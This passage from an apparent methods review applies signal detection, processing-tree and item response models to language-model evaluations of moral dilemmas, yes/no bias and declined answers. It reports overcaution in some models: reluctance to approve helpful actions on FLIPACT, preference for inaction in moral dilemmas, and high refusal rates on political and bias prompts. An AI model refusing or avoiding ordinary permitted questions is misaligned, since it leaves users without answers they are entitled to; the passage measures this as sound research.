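The slope of the z-ROC was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, temperature and question set, ranging from roughly 0.52 to 0.84. In human recognition memory it is typically about 0.80. A slope below 1 means the evidence varies more for correct answers than for wrong ones, perhaps because models have learned some facts very well and others barely. With slopes this low, the simple d′ would change with the threshold much as in the invented example, so Cacioli used d_a instead.

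However, the results on unequal spreads are not entirely consistent. Cacioli also estimated the ratio of the spreads by fitting two bell curves, which should give about the same number as the slope. For the Llama 3 base model, the slope was 0.78 but the fitted ratio was 1.17, and a ratio above 1 would mean that wrong answers varied more. Either the evidence does not follow bell curves or the fit is unreliable. The AUC is safer here because it assumes no particular shape.

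The log-probability of a freely written answer also reflects how natural the wording is to the model. Cacioli compared the log-probabilities of the question set's correct answers with those of the model's own mistakes. In most conditions, the correct answers had lower values, giving a d_a near zero. Replacing the mistakes with randomly chosen wrong answers raised d_a to between 1.7 and 3.4. Laubrock compared the probabilities of two fixed answer words, which avoids much of this problem.

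### Ceiling effects

Sensitivity and criterion cannot be separated when the hit rate or false-alarm rate reaches 0 or 1. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested whether six models could tell words they had produced from words a user had supplied. A model either completed a word pair or copied a complete pair, then judged where the second word came from. When the judgment followed immediately, every model recognised all of its own words.

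With "self-generated" as the response of interest, the hit rate was therefore always 100%. Take 144 words of each kind and apply the log-linear correction, which gives z(H) = 2.70. Then d′ = 2.70 − z(FA) and c = −½ × [2.70 + z(FA)], and eliminating z(FA) leaves

d′ = 5.40 + 2c

d′ and c now contain the same information. In one version of the test, Gemma 3 12B was right about only 47.9% of the supplied words, which gives d′ = 2.65 and c = −1.38. In another version, Llama 3.3 70B was right about 94.4% of them, which gives d′ = 4.27 and c = −0.57. Llama may have discriminated better, or it may only have been less ready to say "self-generated", since it could raise its threshold without losing any hits. Ranjan and colleagues therefore interpret d′ in this experiment as a measure of caution.

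A second experiment avoided the ceiling by delaying the judgments until the model had seen a whole series of word pairs. Without feedback, d′ was close to zero for most models, but it was 2.01 for Llama 3.3 70B in the shorter series.

Telling the models whether each answer was right changed their sensitivity in different directions, but the averages looked like a change in bias alone. Average accuracy rose from 38% to 57% for self-generated words and fell from 76% to 57% for supplied words, so the overall average barely moved. In the shorter series, feedback raised d′ for Llama 3.3 70B to 2.28, while Gemma 3 12B ended up at −0.95 because it systematically swapped the two answers. Selective influence has to hold within each model, and an average over models can hide that it doesn't.

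Graded evidence solves only part of the ceiling problem. It can distinguish cases that all received the same answer, but once every signal case ranks above every noise case, it cannot show how far apart the two groups are.

### A scored evidence scale

Log-odds measure evidence on each model's own scale, so criteria are hard to compare between models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* introduces FLIPACT, a test with a common scale. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. A fixed rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal, from −3 to +3. The correct answer is "yes" only when the score is above zero. The same tool appears in opposite situations, so a model cannot succeed based on the tool alone.

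The measurement model is a logistic curve:

P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−a × (score − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and the crossing point τ (tau), the score at which "yes" reaches 50%, measures the criterion. A positive τ means the model answers "yes" less often than the rule warrants. Of the 21 models with a well-determined τ and reasoning switched off, 18 had a positive value.

The models' median rate of "yes" was 13% to 17% for all three negative scores and 40% to 52% from zero upwards, so their answers depended on whether an action would do harm and very little on how much it would help. In a signal-detection analysis of the same answers, τ followed c/d′ almost perfectly (r = 0.999), so if d′ doubles while c stays the same, τ falls by about half. A lower τ is therefore evidence of a changed criterion only if the slope has stayed roughly constant.

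τ can also include a preference for an answer word. The researchers reversed the question ("Is using the tool a mistake?") and split τ into a threshold for acting and a preference for "no". They used the same half-sum and half-difference that separate trait from agreement bias in a questionnaire. Four of the 16 models, including three versions of Qwen3.5, had a threshold close to zero and a strong preference for "no". The other twelve remained reluctant to act.

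The researchers used *steering* to move the criterion. Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations as it runs. They then trained four models to reproduce the answers of their own steered copies. For comparison, they trained the same models on the correct answers. The table gives the results on new questions.

| Model | Before: a | Before: τ | Copying steered answers: a | Copying steered answers: τ | Learning correct answers: a | Learning correct answers: τ |
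| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 2.33 | 0.55 | −2.11 | 1.09 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 1.88 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36 | 2.17 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.56 | −0.41 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.59 | 3.47 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.16 | 0.08 |

Copying the steered answers moved τ towards acting in all four models without a statistically significant change in a. The researchers considered only steering strengths that left sensitivity nearly unchanged, which weakens this as evidence for separate processes. They also could rule out changes in a of more than 0.12 for only two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B.

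Learning the correct answers raised the slope a and lowered τ. The steeper slope does not fully explain the fall in τ, because the product a × τ, which sets the log-odds of "yes" at a score of zero, also fell, from 1.10 to −0.02 for Qwen3-8B.

Switching on written reasoning significantly raised *a* only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. In Qwen3-8B, it lowered τ from 2.78 to 1.69 without significantly changing *a*.

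The best evidence that sensitivity and criterion move separately comes from benchmarks that were not used to choose the steering strength for the copied answers. The four trained models became more ready to act in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could score. On the five benchmarks with usable answer probabilities, the AUC stayed within 0.02 of its original value, so the models moved along nearly unchanged ROC curves.

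Much of this shift may be a preference for "yes", because most of it changed sign on FLIPACT when the researchers reversed the question. They checked this on When2Call, which tests when a model uses a software tool and has four possible replies, none of them "yes". Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B still moved further towards acting than versions trained only to favour "yes", but for Qwen3-8B, favouring "yes" alone produced at least half of the shift.

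## Moral dilemmas and the processing-tree model

Signal detection theory explains an answer with two quantities, sensitivity and criterion, but answers to moral dilemmas have at least three possible causes. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five people. Someone who refuses to push him may be following a norm against killing or may dislike acting in any situation. Someone who agrees may want to save the most lives or may not mind causing harm.

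As Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology*, people who score high on psychopathy are more willing to sacrifice one person for several, which could mean that they care more about the greater good. In 2017, Gawronski and other psychologists tested this with a processing tree that separates the influence of consequences (C), norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). In one of their samples, high scorers responded less to consequences than low scorers did, and they did not respond to norms at all.

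This tree, the *CNI model*, has three steps:

- With probability C, the answer follows the consequences. The respondent accepts the action if its benefits exceed its costs and rejects it otherwise.
- If the consequences don't decide the answer, a moral norm decides it with probability N.
- If neither decides it, the respondent chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. A value of 0.5 means no preference.

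### Four types of dilemma

One dilemma is not enough to estimate three parameters, so each scenario has four versions. In the scenario below, a hospital director decides what to do about a student with a weak immune system who has caught a contagious virus.

| Type of action | What the director would do | Effect on other people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden, benefits exceed costs | Give the student a drug that will kill her | Stops a virus that is deadly to children and older people |
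| Forbidden, costs exceed benefits | Give the student a drug that will kill her | Stops a virus that causes stomach cramps |
| Required, benefits exceed costs | Send the student home for treatment that she needs to survive | May spread a virus that causes stomach cramps |
| Required, costs exceed benefits | Send the student home for treatment that she needs to survive | May spread a virus that is deadly to children and older people |

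A respondent can accept a forbidden action whose benefits exceed its costs in two ways. The consequences may decide the answer, which has probability C. Or neither the consequences nor the norm decides it and the respondent leans towards action, which has probability (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I). Call this second probability B. It appears in all four equations, because a general lean towards action works the same way in every dilemma:

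forbidden, benefits exceed costs: P(accept) = C + B

forbidden, costs exceed benefits: P(accept) = B

required, benefits exceed costs: P(accept) = C + (1 − C) × N + B

required, costs exceed benefits: P(accept) = (1 − C) × N + B

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves C. Subtracting the second from the fourth leaves (1 − C) × N, which gives N once C is known. B then gives I.

Suppose C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5. Then B = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28, and the four acceptance rates are 48%, 28%, 72% and 52%. These parameter values are fairly typical of people. In the eight studies that Gawronski and others published in 2017, the group estimates ranged from 0.13 to 0.27 for C, from 0 to 0.40 for N and from 0.44 to 0.61 for I.

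Subtracting the fourth equation from the third also leaves C. The tree therefore predicts that better consequences raise acceptance by the same amount whether the action is forbidden or required. Because the tree fits four rates with three parameters, this is its only testable prediction.

### The estimates for three language models

Wu and Deng (2025), in *What Counts Underlying LLMs’ Moral Dilemma Judgments?*, fitted the tree to three older open models. They used 48 dilemmas, made up of 12 scenarios in four versions each, and asked every question ten times at temperature 0. The models answered "yes" or "no" and rated their certainty from 1 to 7. The prompt also told them whether other people could observe the decision. The table shows the results for decisions that others could not observe.

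| | Qwen-1.5-14B | Llama3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted: forbidden, benefits exceed costs | 0 | 0.092 | 0.667 |
| Accepted: forbidden, costs exceed benefits | 0 | 0.083 | 0.583 |
| Accepted: required, benefits exceed costs | 0.417 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Accepted: required, costs exceed benefits | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.917 |
| C | 0 | 0.052 | 0 |
| N | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.208 |
| I | 1 | 0.820 | 0.211 |

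Wu and Deng concluded that all three models respond to norms rather than consequences, that Qwen and Llama prefer inaction, and that DeepSeek-R1 prefers action. All three values of I lie well outside the human range.

Qwen's confidence intervals for N and I appear to have been swapped. The reported interval is 0.871 to 1.13 for N = 0.500 and 0.429 to 0.571 for I = 1, so neither interval contains its estimate. The row for Qwen with observers has the same problem. In a later table on decisions made in pairs, Qwen's intervals match their estimates.

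### Does the tree fit?

Wu and Deng report no test of how well the tree fits their data. The checks that follow are new calculations from their published rates.

For DeepSeek-R1, C = 0, N = 0.208 and I = 0.211 give B = 0.792 × 0.789 = 0.625. The tree then predicts these acceptance rates:

| Type of action | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden, benefits exceed costs | 0.625 | 0.667 |
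| Forbidden, costs exceed benefits | 0.625 | 0.583 |
| Required, benefits exceed costs | 0.833 | 0.750 |
| Required, costs exceed benefits | 0.833 | 0.917 |

Better consequences raised DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of forbidden actions by 8 percentage points and lowered its acceptance of required ones by 17 points. The processing tree represents both changes with a single parameter, C, which cannot be negative, so the best estimate of C is 0. Because this estimate combines two opposite effects, it is poor evidence that DeepSeek-R1 ignored consequences.

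The usual measure of misfit is G². It compares the observed and predicted numbers of acceptances and rejections:

G² = 2 × sum of [observed count × ln(observed count / predicted count)]

With one prediction that can fail (one degree of freedom), a G² above 3.84 is a significant misfit at the 5% level. This threshold is approximate here because some estimates are at their limits of 0 or 1. G² also grows in proportion to the number of answers, so the test result can depend on whether ten repeats count as ten answers or as one.

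| Model | G² with 480 independent answers | G² with 48 independent answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.2 | 1.4 |

The tree fails for all three models if the repeats count as independent, and for none of them if they don't.

The repeats seem to have added almost no information, as one would expect at temperature 0. Each acceptance rate covers 12 scenarios asked ten times each, so it could be any multiple of 1/120. But if a model never changes its answer between repeats, the rate must be a multiple of 1/12. Across all conditions, 43 of the 48 published rates are multiples of 1/12.

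Counting only 48 answers makes the fit acceptable but the estimates much less precise. The published interval for DeepSeek-R1's N, 0.131 to 0.286, is what 480 independent answers would give. With 48 answers it would be about three times as wide, from roughly −0.04 to 0.45, and would include zero. The interval for I would run from about 0.05 to 0.37, which still indicates a lean towards action. There may be even fewer than 48 independent answers, because the four versions of a scenario share much of their text.

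The evidence for an effect of being observed is similarly weak. Qwen's N fell from 0.500 to 0.333 when the prompt mentioned observers, which Wu and Deng interpret as weaker alignment with moral norms. This means Qwen accepted 12 of the 24 required actions without observers and 8 with them. Even if no other answers changed, a sign test would give p = 0.125.

### Reading parameters from ratings

Some researchers use the four types of dilemma without fitting the tree. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, asked six models to rate actions from 1 to 7, either alone or after a discussion with one or two copies of themselves. All six models became more accepting of directly harming one person to help others after discussion, in a separate set of dilemmas. In the CNI dilemmas, the average rating rose significantly for only one type, in which both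 the norm and the consequences favour acting. The researchers took this as a sign that discussion makes models more sensitive to consequences (C) while leaving N and I unchanged.

The equations don't support that interpretation. If C rises from 0.2 to 0.3 in the earlier example, acceptance of required actions with greater benefits rises from 72% to 75.5%. Acceptance of forbidden actions with greater benefits rises more, from 48% to 54.5%, and acceptance of the other two types falls. No change in a single parameter would raise acceptance of just one type. The observed pattern may be partly noise, and ratings may not behave like yes/no answers, but an evaluator who wants to know which parameter changed should fit the model.

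### Do respondents see the dilemmas as intended?

The CNI model has persistent critics in psychology. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, focus on dilemmas in which the norm and the consequences support the same choice. They call a response that goes against both "perverse". In the first of the 2017 studies, people accepted 29% of the actions that both considerations opposed and rejected 32% of those that both favoured. The model attributes such responses to a general preference for action or inaction. Baron and Goodwin think most of them come from people who disagree with the researchers about which norm applies or which outcome is worse.

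They tested this by asking 100 people what the decision-maker in several dilemmas should do, and then which option had the better outcome and which one a moral rule favoured. On the two scenarios taken from the 2017 studies, 26% to 40% of responses were perverse under the researchers' classification, but only 4% to 9% were perverse under the respondents' own classification.

In *On the validity of the CNI model of moral decision-making*, Gawronski, Conway and colleagues (2020) replied that the parameters describe patterns of behaviour, not conscious reasoning. A person can respond differently to forbidden and required actions, which is all that N measures, without thinking about a rule. They also noted that the tree had fitted the data in 21 of their 23 published studies with the original dilemmas.

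A good fit is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem, because the only prediction that can fail is that consequences have equal effects on forbidden and required actions. A good fit does not show that respondents understood the dilemmas as intended, and Baron and Goodwin (2021), in a rejoinder also titled *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, note that a model can fit well and still misestimate its parameters.

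Better evidence comes from manipulations that affect only one parameter. Gawronski and Ng describe four experiments in which saying that outcomes "might" rather than "will" happen lowered C without reliably changing N or I. C should show this selective influence if it measures sensitivity to consequences. No one seems to have run the same check on language models, although it would only require changing a few words in each dilemma.

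In their reply, Gawronski and colleagues did concede that one scenario was faulty. In it, a president decides whether to pay a ransom for an abducted journalist, and the norm is supposed to require payment. In six of the eight studies from 2017, the norm had no significant effect on the answers, and in the other two it had the opposite of the intended effect. They therefore advised researchers to drop the scenario, but Wu and Deng kept it and printed it as their example.

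An evaluator can easily check how a language model interprets the dilemmas by asking it Baron and Goodwin's extra questions in separate conversations. Qwen rejected 7 of the 12 actions that both the norm and the consequences favoured. If it also answered that no rule required those actions, its high I would partly reflect how it interpreted the dilemmas.

### Unequal norms and unequal consequences

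The tree uses a single N parameter for forbidden and required actions. Baron and Goodwin object that the two norms differ in strength. In one scenario, the forbidden action is to kill a patient for his organs, and the required action is to stop another surgeon from doing so. Most people would consider the ban on killing much stricter than the duty to intervene. Gawronski and colleagues answer that the difference between N and I captures this asymmetry, since a respondent who obeys prohibitions but neglects duties will appear to prefer inaction. This may preserve the model's fit, but it means that the I parameter partly measures the unequal strength of the norms.

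The tree has the same problem with consequences, because it uses one C for benefits as different as preventing stomach cramps and preventing deaths. *Norm conflicts and morality* (Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer, 2026) uses an extended tree for tasks in which people may skip a dilemma when they are uncertain. The additional response supplies enough data to estimate a separate C for each type of dilemma and a separate N for each kind of norm. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the version with separate values described the data best.

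Gawronski and Ng doubt that this result carries over to the original task. Norms were stronger for required actions, which contradicts a large body of research, so the option to skip may have changed people's answers. About 74% of the skips occurred where norms and consequences conflict. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer have since compared the two response formats and favour the one with the skip option. The dispute remains open, but the assumption of equal parameters can barely be tested with the original four acceptance rates.

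### Equivalent trees

Baron and Goodwin also question the order of the steps. The data don't show that respondents consider consequences before norms, and a tree that starts with norms predicts the same four rates. *CAN Algorithm* describes a third tree, in which norms and consequences act in parallel and the stronger one wins. The table shows what each tree gives for the rates in the earlier example (48%, 28%, 72% and 52%).

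| Tree | Influence of consequences | Influence of norms | Inaction if neither decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consequences first | C = 0.20 | N = 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Norms first | C = 0.26 | N = 0.24 | 0.50 |
| In parallel | Decide 20% of all answers | Decide 24% of all answers | 0.50 |

This respondent seems more sensitive to norms than to consequences when the tree puts consequences first, but the ranking reverses when norms come first. A statement that a language model "cares more about norms than consequences" can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of tree. This particular objection does not apply to Wu and Deng's conclusion, because their estimates of C are at or near zero.

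Comparisons between groups are more robust. Gawronski and Ng report that all the original 2017 findings held when the order was reversed. Baron and Goodwin accept that the order has made no difference in most studies so far, but maintain that it could.

A more serious problem is that the parameter I can be impossible to estimate when the dilemmas are clear. In their rejoinder, Baron and Goodwin imagine a choice between two medical tests in which nobody gives a perverse response and half the people follow each principle. The acceptance rates are then 50%, 0%, 100% and 50%, which gives C = 0.5 and N = 1 and leaves no answers for the last step, where I is estimated. A language model that understands every dilemma could easily produce such data.

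Their first paper also warns about the software researchers normally use to fit the tree. The software seems to treat each answer as independent and to ignore differences between respondents and between dilemmas. Wu and Deng used the same software, which would explain why their intervals correspond to 480 independent answers. Pooling different respondents can also distort the estimates themselves.

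### Reluctance to act or a habit of saying "no"

Gawronski and colleagues also concede that a high I may reflect an aversion to causing harm, which many philosophers would count as a moral principle, or a response bias unrelated to morality. Even in people, I is the least reliable of the three parameters. Over one month, its test–retest correlation was 0.41, compared with 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N.

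Some evidence suggests that, in people, the I parameter reflects more than a preference for the word "no". It is higher when people are asked "Would you do it?" than when they are asked "Is it acceptable?" Because "no" stands for inaction in both wordings, a fixed habit of saying "no" would not explain the difference.

Language models often appear to favour inaction. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 were more likely than a sample of 285 people to endorse doing nothing. But in Wu and Deng's dilemmas "yes" always means action, so a model that favours "no" would get a high I even if it had no reluctance to act. DeepSeek-R1's low I could come from a bias towards "yes", which the prompt may have encouraged by giving "Yes-5" as its example answer.

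A habit of saying "no" can distort the other parameters too. Suppose the respondent with C = 0.2, N = 0.3 and I = 0.5 now says "no" to half of the questions without considering their content. All four acceptance rates halve, to 24%, 14%, 36% and 26%. The tree still fits perfectly but returns C = 0.10, N = 0.13 and I = 0.82, the same value of I as Llama3-8B's. The respondent now seems less responsive to both consequences and norms, although its moral sensitivity on the other half of the questions has not changed.

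### Separating stance, position, word and verdict

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) tested what makes a model favour one answer. He used 20 established moral dilemmas where one course of action has the better overall outcome and the other follows a moral rule. He ran ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families with different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million calls.

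A yes/no answer combines a verdict that affirms or rejects what the question proposes, the word "yes" or "no", and the position of that word in the list of options. Huang separates these from each other and from the model's *stance*, which is how strongly it favours the course of action with the better outcome.

The basic comparison uses two opposite questions, such as whether the model approves of the course or opposes it. Let p₁ be the probability of endorsing the course when "yes" endorses it, and p₂ the probability when "no" does. Then

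stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂

If a model answers "yes" to the first question 80% of the time and "no" to the second 60% of the time, its stance is 0.4 and its pull towards "yes" is 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. The sum and difference serve the same purpose here as they do for agreement bias in questionnaires.

Huang then asked both questions with "yes" printed first and with "no" printed first. Call the two pulls d₁ and d₂:

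pull of the word = (d₁ + d₂)/2

pull of the position = (d₁ − d₂)/2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, d₁ was −0.91. The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21, which implies a d₂ of −0.49. The model favoured "no" and whichever option came last, so both preferences led to "no" when "yes" was printed first and partly cancelled out when "no" was printed first.

A preference for the word "yes" still can't be separated from a preference for affirming, because "yes" always affirms what the question proposes. Huang therefore replaced the words with letters. He varied which question the model saw, which letter stood for the affirmative verdict and which option came first, giving eight combinations. Averaging over the letters and positions leaves the preference for affirming, which Huang calls *verdict attachment*. It is close to acquiescence, although he avoids that term.

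| Configuration | Total pull, "yes" printed first | Word | Position | Verdict, measured with letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The verdict effects for the two Claude models were not distinguishable from zero, while Luna's had an interval of 0.27 to 0.58. Luna's preference also appeared when numbers, symbols or other labels replaced the letters, with values between 0.16 and 0.42. Each of the 23 configurations had at least one effect whose interval excluded zero, though Huang did not adjust the intervals for the many comparisons.

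He argues that a test with opposite yes/no questions would wrongly pass Luna because it cannot reveal attachment to the verdict. This goes a little too far. In the yes/no format, the "word" effect already includes any preference for affirming, and Luna's total was close to zero. Either a preference for the word "no" cancels the preference for affirming, or that preference is weaker when the options are "yes" and "no". Cancellation would fit the opposite leans that Huang, Lu and Cai found in yes/no and letter answers. Either way, the test correctly shows that Luna's yes/no answers have little overall bias, but the result would not carry over to other formats.

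### When the habits matter

Reasoning weakened some of these effects. It moved the total pull towards zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.31 for Haiku 4.5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the position effect but did not reliably change the word effect. Luna's attachment to the verdict fell from 0.42 to 0.22 as the reasoning setting increased, while its total pull on yes/no questions hardly changed. The setting does not reliably indicate how much a model reasons. On low effort, Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99% of calls.

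The habits also depend on how clear-cut the dilemma is for the model. Huang describes this with a logistic curve:

P(endorse) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance, which Huang measured separately by having it rate how acceptable each course of action was on numerical scales. The offset m is the strength of the habit, which adds to the stance in one version of the question and subtracts from it in the other. The width s is small if the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other and large if it hedges.

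With m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, a model with a neutral stance endorses the course 73% of the time in one version and 27% in the other, a gap of 46 points. With a stance of 0.8, the rates are 99% and 95%, a gap of only 4 points. Similarly, in the CNI tree, I affects only the answers that consequences and norms leave undecided.

A small average pull can therefore mean several things. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to neutral on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still showed almost no pull from the answer word, which is good evidence that the word doesn't affect its answers. Gemini 3 Flash was close to neutral on only three dilemmas. The fit suggests that it has a strong bias toward "no" and a weaker one toward the first option, but its strong leanings on the other dilemmas mostly hide both biases.

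Unlike Wu and Deng, Huang treats the dilemma as the unit of analysis. He computes confidence intervals by resampling the dilemmas, and each comparison has at most 18. The 1.35 million calls make the probabilities for those dilemmas precise, but they provide no information about dilemmas he did not use.

He also tried removing the answer options. The models stated their decision in their own words, and a second model recorded which course they had chosen. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. The median correlation between the resulting stances and the numerical ratings was 0.87. Free text avoids bias toward a particular word, letter or position, but it requires a second model call for each answer.

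### A test for the inaction parameter

Huang's experiment does not establish what the I parameter measures, because its two options do not correspond to action and inaction. An evaluator could test this by asking all 48 CNI dilemmas in a second wording, such as "Is it unacceptable to do this?", so that "yes" means inaction. If a model has an I of 0.82 in the original wording because it is reluctant to act, I should stay at 0.82 in the second, but if the cause is a preference for answering "no", I should fall to 0.18.

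Values in between would indicate a mixture. Suppose I is 0.82 in the original wording and 0.60 in the reversed one. The log-odds are 1.52 and 0.41, so half their sum, 0.96, estimates the reluctance to act, and half their difference, 0.56, estimates the preference for "no". Without that preference, I would be 0.72. This calculation assumes that the preference affects only the last step of the tree. If C and N also differed between the two wordings, the preference would probably be affecting earlier steps.

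The closest existing evidence comes from FLIPACT, the test about humidifiers and other tools. Reversing the question showed that some models had only a preference for "no", while most had a real reluctance to act. The same value of I could therefore mean different things in different language models.

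## Separating declined answers from opinions and knowledge

When a model declines some questions, the ones it answers are a selected sample, and scores computed from them can mislead. Suppose a model would give left-leaning answers to 50 of 100 political statements and right-leaning answers to the other 50. If it declines 10 of the first group and 40 of the second, 80% of its remaining answers lean left, although it has no overall lean. The measured lean depends on how the evaluator treats the 50 declined statements.

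| Treatment of the declined statements | Left-leaning share |
| --- | --- |
| Leave them out | 80% |
| Count each as halfway between left and right | 65% |
| Assume they would all lean right | 40% |
| Assume they would all lean left | 90% |
| Use the answers the model would have given | 50% |

Evaluators usually can't calculate the last row. The two rows above it give worst-case bounds. *JudgeSense* (2026) reports such bounds for language models used as judges. One judge in that benchmark declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none.

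The first two treatments are common. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, leaves refusals out and checks the results by filling in each item's most common answer. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) replaced missing answers to a Swiss political questionnaire with the midpoint. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) lists safety refusals, along with network delays, as data "missing completely at random", which would mean they are unrelated to the question or the answer.

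That assumption can fail badly. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, asked three small models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. With refusals excluded, a language model judge flagged responses about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as those about Americans. Scoring refusals as ordinary responses didn't correct for the difference in refusal rates. It lowered the ratio to 2.03, because the judge considered most refusals unbiased. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate separately from the bias in the answers.

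### Item response trees

Psychologists have the same difficulty with skipped test questions. De Boeck and Partchev (2012), in *IRTrees*, point out that counting skipped questions as wrong and treating them as missing at random both rest on untested assumptions. Their alternative is an *item response tree*, a processing tree in which each branching point has its own item response model. The first branch decides whether the respondent answers, and the second decides whether the answer is right:

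A = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ₁ + β₁)))

C = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ₂ + β₂)))

A is the probability of answering and C is the probability of being right, given an answer. The respondent's willingness to answer is θ₁ and its ability is θ₂. The question also has two parameters: β₁ is higher if it tends to get an answer, and β₂ is higher if it is easy. The three outcomes then have these probabilities:

declined: 1 − A

wrong: A × (1 − C)

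right: A × C

A model with A = 0.75 and C = 0.60 gets 45% of the questions right, as does a model with A = 0.90 and C = 0.50. The first model declines more often but is more accurate when it answers. Unlike in the tree for moral dilemmas, only one path leads to each outcome, so the counts determine both probabilities directly.

With many respondents, the analyst can also estimate the correlation between θ₁ and θ₂. A positive correlation would mean that more able respondents decline less, so a refusal would be some evidence of lower ability.

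### Avoidance and ideology in six models

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) applied two stages of this kind to political opinions. They wrote 105 statements about economic and social issues in the United States, such as "Abortion should be illegal" and "It is the duty of the government to pay pensions". They tested six models: GPT-3.5 (labelled ChatGPT), the one-billion-parameter LLaMa 3.2, and a left-wing and a right-wing version of each that they had fine-tuned. Each model responded to every statement 105 times in its own words. Another language model then sorted the replies into four degrees of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

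The first stage is a two-parameter logistic model in which the outcome is whether a language model declines to answer, not whether it answers correctly. A language model with a high θ declines readily, and language models rarely decline to answer statements with high difficulty. Discrimination was highest for the statement that governments should put economic growth before economic equality.

The second stage covers only the replies that took a position. Its *generalized partial credit model* extends the two-parameter logistic to ordered categories by comparing each category with the one below it:

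log-odds of category k rather than k − 1 = a(θ − b_k)

Here θ is a new trait, the model's position from left to right, and the left-leaning statements are reverse-scored. Three thresholds b separate the four categories and can be unevenly spaced. The table shows two invented right-leaning statements, both with a = 1, for a respondent with θ = 1.

| Thresholds | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Agree | Strongly agree |
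| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1, 0, 1 | 2% | 15% | 41% | 41% |
| −1, 0, 3 | 3% | 24% | 64% | 9% |

A respondent has to be much more right-wing to strongly agree with the second statement than with the first, but a simple average gives strong agreement the same value for both. The thresholds affect the ranking of models only when the models decline different statements. If all the models have answered the same statements, θ depends only on the total score, weighted by a.

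(The formulas in the paper have a minus sign in the denominator where a plus belongs. The second one also describes a sequential model, in which a respondent moves up the categories one step at a time, and not the partial credit model that the paper names.)

The avoidance rates differed greatly. The last two columns of the table, calculated from these rates, use a scale from −1 (every answer strongly left) to +1 (every answer strongly right).

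| Model | Declined | Statements answered per run | Largest possible lean if declining counts as neutral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 92.55% | 8 | 0.07 |
| Left-GPT | 0.42% | 105 | 1.00 |
| Right-GPT | 1.66% | 103 | 0.98 |
| LLaMa 3.2 | 55.02% | 47 | 0.45 |
| Left-LLaMa | 3.54% | 101 | 0.96 |
| Right-LLaMa | 12.56% | 92 | 0.87 |

A simple average could therefore make ChatGPT look neutral or extreme. If declined answers count as neutral, its score has to be close to zero. If the average leaves them out, the score depends on about eight statements per run and could be anything from −1 to +1.

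The paper plots the ideology estimates but doesn't give the numbers. The unmodified LLaMa falls between its left-wing and right-wing versions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models mostly avoid political questions and are less biased than earlier studies suggested.

ChatGPT's avoidance is clear, but the evidence that it is neutral is weak. It supplied under 2% of the answers in the second stage, while the four fine-tuned models supplied 88%, so the statement parameters mostly reflect the fine-tuned models' answers. The sorting scheme also had no neutral category, so a reply that explained both sides would probably have counted as declining, even though it engaged with the statement.

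Declining can also bring back agreement bias. The researchers scored 53 of the 105 statements as left-leaning, so a habit of agreeing nearly cancels out over the full set. If a model answered only eight statements and six of them were left-leaning, half of the bias would remain in its score.

Wachter and colleagues fitted the two stages separately, so they did not estimate how avoidance relates to ideology. Even a joint model with a single correlation might miss the relationship, because the pattern is nonlinear, with the left-wing and right-wing versions both declining rarely and the unmodified models declining often.

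### The Refusal Index

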